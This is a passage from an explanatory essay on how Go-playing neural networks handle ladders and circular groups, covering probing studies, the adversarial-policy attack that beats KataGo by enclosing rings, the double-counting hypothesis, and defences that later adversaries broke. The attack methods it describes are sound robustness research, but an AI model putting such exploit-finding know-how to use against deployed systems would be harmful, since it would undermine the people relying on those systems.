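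Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a network much more like Leela Zero, with nine convolutional layers and no memory. A probe on all its layers predicted moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, and separate probes showed the plan improving over the early layers. The researchers counted this as a plan the network uses, but the results they describe for this network concern the probe's accuracy, not the effect of changing the plan. The network is still a counterexample to the idea that a convolutional network needs repeated passes to represent a long sequence of moves.

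A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed how the network with a memory builds its plan. Individual channels stand for directions, so if the "right" channel is active on a square, a box that reaches that square will go right. The network's filters extend these paths from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. This mechanism chooses between plans, although the 2024 study had found no sign that the network compares them.

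Changing the path channels for the movements of boxes and the player made the Sokoban network take a different action in 88% of cases. A similar result in Leela Zero would have been stronger evidence of look-ahead, but the channels that resembled future moves had no effect, and channel 118 hardly changed when the ladder disappeared. Leela Zero's errors on ladders of unusual length do not count strongly against planning, because the Sokoban network plans and still failed on simple zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares.

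The difference between a heuristic and a plan is also smaller than it sounds. A filter that extends a path square by square does much the same calculation as one that spreads a signal along a diagonal, and both give the right answer for a single stone on the ladder's path. They would give different answers for more complicated breakers, such as a stone that helps White only because Black must first answer a threat against another group. Du did not test such breakers. Her experiments make a simple rule the best explanation for how Leela Zero handles single-stone breakers at moderate distances, but it may handle harder ladders in another way.

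## 2022 to 2026: the capture of circular groups and the search for its cause

Leela Zero and other strong Go programs also misjudge circular groups, which are large groups of connected stones that close into a ring. Shortly before Du published the ladder study, other researchers showed that a very weak opponent could exploit this error to win games. Du proposed using her methods to find the cause, which might be a faulty way of counting liberties.

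### An adversary that loses to amateurs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained an adversary, a program built only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. In its tree search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run this network on any position but did not give the adversary access to the network's weights.

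Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. They blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary against the protected version, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. The second adversary found the attack on circular groups.

The adversary first builds, in one quarter of the board, a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring and captures it. In one game the researchers analysed, the adversary began the inner group at move 20 and the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with a move that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances was typically above 99% for most of a game, and it often collapsed only one move before the capture.

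With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. More search helps in many positions. However, when the researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each, it chose a losing move every time. The adversary plays badly, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

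Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These figures probably understate how vulnerable the two programs are, because the adversary still predicted its opponent's replies with KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned the attack from the game records and beat Leela Zero without computer help at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on a public server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone handicap.

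Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo directly on positions with circular groups and found that their networks misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo's did. Leela Zero was therefore a suitable network for studying the cause, but Du had not studied this attack. One group in Redwood's REMIX programme had worked on a related problem with liberty counting and had not got very far. Du still thought a rough explanation would probably not be hard to find.

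### Wu's hypothesis: liberties counted more than once

Wu suspects that the error comes from how a convolutional network counts liberties. Its filters reach only neighbouring points, so it can add up the liberties of a long group only by passing partial counts from stone to stone. It could use one channel for each direction. At each stone, one channel would add the adjacent liberties to the count arriving from the east and pass the sum west, while another would do the same in the opposite direction. The total at any stone would then be its own liberties plus the counts arriving from both sides.

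For example, suppose a straight line of 16 stones has four liberties, next to the 3rd, 7th, 11th and 15th stones, and opposing stones fill all the other points next to the group. The count at the third stone starts at 1. It rises to 2 after four steps, when the liberty at the seventh stone arrives, to 3 after eight steps and to 4 after twelve. It then stays at 4, the correct total, because there are no more liberties to add.

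Suppose the same line is bent into the outline of a 5-by-5 square, so that its two ends touch and there is one liberty outside the middle of each side. After eight steps, the liberty on the far side has reached the third stone from both directions, and the network counts it twice. After 16 steps, the third stone's own liberty has gone all the way around the square, and the network counts it again.

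| Steps | Total at the third stone, line | Total at the third stone, ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 9 |
| 32 | 4 | 17 |

Each further circuit adds 8 to the total, although the group still has only four liberties. Leela Zero's 40 layers contain 80 filters, enough for five circuits of this ring at one step per filter. A real network would probably learn something less tidy, but it could make the same kind of mistake.

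To count correctly, the network would have to track which stones each partial count already covers. Wu compared the problem to a program that explores connected points without recording where it has been, a common shortcut that can work on branching shapes but fail on loops. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should not cause this problem, because a few layers can recognise the whole shape and it appears in almost every game. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to replace a simple rule that nearly always worked.

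Another participant doubted that this fully explained the error, since KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that this suggested that the ring itself was the cause. In many positions, he had broken the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded, and the error had disappeared. The error also seemed to be the same whether most of the liberties were outside the ring or shared with the group inside it. After KataGo's training began to include some games that started with circular groups, its predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months, which supports the idea that these positions had been too rare in its earlier training.

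Wu was more than 70% confident that local message passing and scarce data were the main reasons for the error, even if some details were wrong. His tests are good evidence that the closed ring triggers the error, but they do not show that the network counts anything twice, since any rule that fails on closed loops would give the same results. Wu acknowledged that he had not directly confirmed the double counting.

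In a comment on Du's post, he advised researchers to study eyes before liberties. His tests suggested that the networks misjudge eyes in the same way as liberties, and the effect should be easier to see with eyes. A network that counts one eye as two should rate the group as completely safe, whereas the effect of extra liberties depends on the surrounding stones. Expert players also care less about the number of liberties than about how many moves the opponent would actually need to capture the group, which is harder to define and to find inside a network.

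KataGo's inputs already include liberty counts up to three, so the network does not have to count liberties itself when a ring is close to capture. Yet its estimate often stays high until the last moment, which is another reason to suspect that an overcount of eyes explains the error better than an overcount of liberties.

### Two channels that respond to the ring

The team that developed the attack also looked for the error inside KataGo. They compared the network's internal numbers on pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones. In three pairs, the change broke the ring or left it incomplete but barely affected the score, the best moves or the safety of any group. One of these pairs came from a position the researchers had constructed and the other two from real games, one of them slightly modified. In a fourth pair, the control, the ring was broken on both boards.

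The researchers used nine versions of KataGo's 40-layer network, without search. The last two had trained on circular groups. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that two channels at layer 26, M4 and K15, stood out in all three pairs with a ring. Their values changed across the whole board when the ring was broken. They showed no unusual change in the control pair.

On the same board with a ring, these two channels also differed strongly between an ordinary version of the network and the latest version trained on circular groups. The nine versions were similar up to about layer 11. The latest version then diverged from the others, slightly at first and much more from about layer 21. The researchers concluded that the misjudgement probably happens in the later layers, and that the two channels at layer 26 may reflect it rather than cause it.

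Unlike Du in her work on channel 118, the KataGo researchers compared the channels' values without replacing any, so their results show an association, not a cause. The two channels might carry the network's estimate of who is winning. Breaking the ring can change that estimate a lot, and so can training on circular groups, so such channels would differ in both comparisons. The difference was weaker in the pair where the ring was safe anyway, but this fits equally well whether the channels estimate who is winning or detect rings.

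Activation patching could help separate the two. A researcher could copy the activations at M4 and K15 from the run on the board with a broken ring into the run on the board with a complete ring, then measure how much the winning estimate recovers. Repeating the test on earlier layers could show where the error starts. No one seems to have published such an experiment.

The late divergence is compatible with Wu's hypothesis. In a ring of 40 stones, partial counts travelling in opposite directions would first meet on the far side after about 20 steps, which takes ten layers with two filters each. The error could then grow in later layers. But the layer numbers are too imprecise to distinguish Wu's hypothesis from other explanations.

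### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting about 0.08% of its training games from positions Wu had selected by hand, which contained circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against the newest large network, even when that network played without search. The researchers then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but in the sample game they published, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of a corner as before.

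Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. First, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary. Second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, originally designed for image recognition. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won.

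| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | Circular group | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | Larger, oblong circular group | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Circular group, final adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
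| Nine rounds of training | Circular group, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Circular group | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that does not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The attack became less effective as KataGo searched more.

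The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries in the series most of the time when it used some search. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, training this adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it attacked. The adversaries also varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human defender, but KataGo's training against one variation did not carry over well to others.

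This qualifies the scarce-data part of Wu's hypothesis. Training on some circular groups helped with similar ones but did not produce a general rule for closed loops. A participant in the 2023 discussion had described how this might happen. If a network cannot recognise rings in general, it may learn to avoid them in one corner, and the adversary can then build them in another.

### What the transformer result implies

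The transformer had 16 layers and learned from its own games. Tseng and colleagues estimated that it played at the level of the best humans when it used 32,768 visits per move. The original adversary loses to amateurs and was trained only against convolutional networks, but it won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. The transformer misjudged circular groups even on 11-by-11 boards.

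Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution does not cause the weakness, but they left open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would avoid it. They thought self-play training was the likely cause, because a network that plays only against opponents that play as it does may never explore the positions that expose its errors. Wu had said in advance that he did not know whether a transformer would do better.

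The result shows that a network can have this weakness even if its design does not restrict it to passing information between neighbours, but it does not show that convolutional networks count correctly. The two designs could fail for different reasons, or a transformer could learn the same local counting rule because the rule is simple and nearly always works. Wu's explanation could therefore still be right for Leela Zero and KataGo, but it is a less convincing explanation of why so many Go programs have the problem.

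*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Tai-Lin Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the network's design still matters. It compared a ten-layer convolutional network with a ten-layer network in which three of the layers were transformers. On 24 games from the original attack, the mixed design reduced the "attack probability" from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also raised ladder recognition accuracy in human games from 59.15% to 80.01%, so both problems seem to become easier when distant points can exchange information directly.

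Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, without self-play. The convolutional network was still highly vulnerable, which suggests that self-play is not necessary for the weakness. Large rings are rare in human games too, so scarce data could explain the weakness with or without self-play. But the networks were small, and Ju and colleagues tested them on games from an existing adversary. Tseng and colleagues had found that a defence can look strong in such a test and fail once someone trains a new adversary against it.

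### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since moved to transformers. In May 2026, its developers added experimental code for training them, but the playing program could not yet run the resulting networks (*Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, 2026). The first official version that could run them came out on 29 July, and on 25 August the project announced that self-play would soon switch to them. The developers describe the transformers as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but said in September that training problems were probably still holding the new networks back. By November, a transformer was the strongest reliably rated network on the project's site.

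The project's update log has no record of a test of these networks on circular groups, and no one seems to have published one elsewhere. The experiment by Tseng and colleagues is a reason to expect some weakness, but their transformer was smaller and learned only from its own games, whereas KataGo's training has included circular groups since December 2022. No newer study of KataGo's internal computations appears to test the two channels at layer 26 or follow the count around a ring.

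In July 2026, shortly before the first transformer release, KataGo lost a match 2–1 to Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean player ranked first in the world, who received a two-stone handicap. 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* that Shin lost the first game and won the third by 11.5 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

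*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), an account of the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, values the handicap at about 17 points. Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening, to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He then defended his lead and won by 4.5 points. Go programs used to misplay some variations of this opening, but Wu had dealt with that by adding many of them to KataGo's training.

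The result surprised Du because she had thought KataGo was far ahead of any human. As far as she could tell, Shin had not used an exploit like the attack on circular groups. Shin received a two-stone handicap from KataGo, while Pelrine, a much weaker player, had given a KataGo program nine stones and still won by capturing a circular group.
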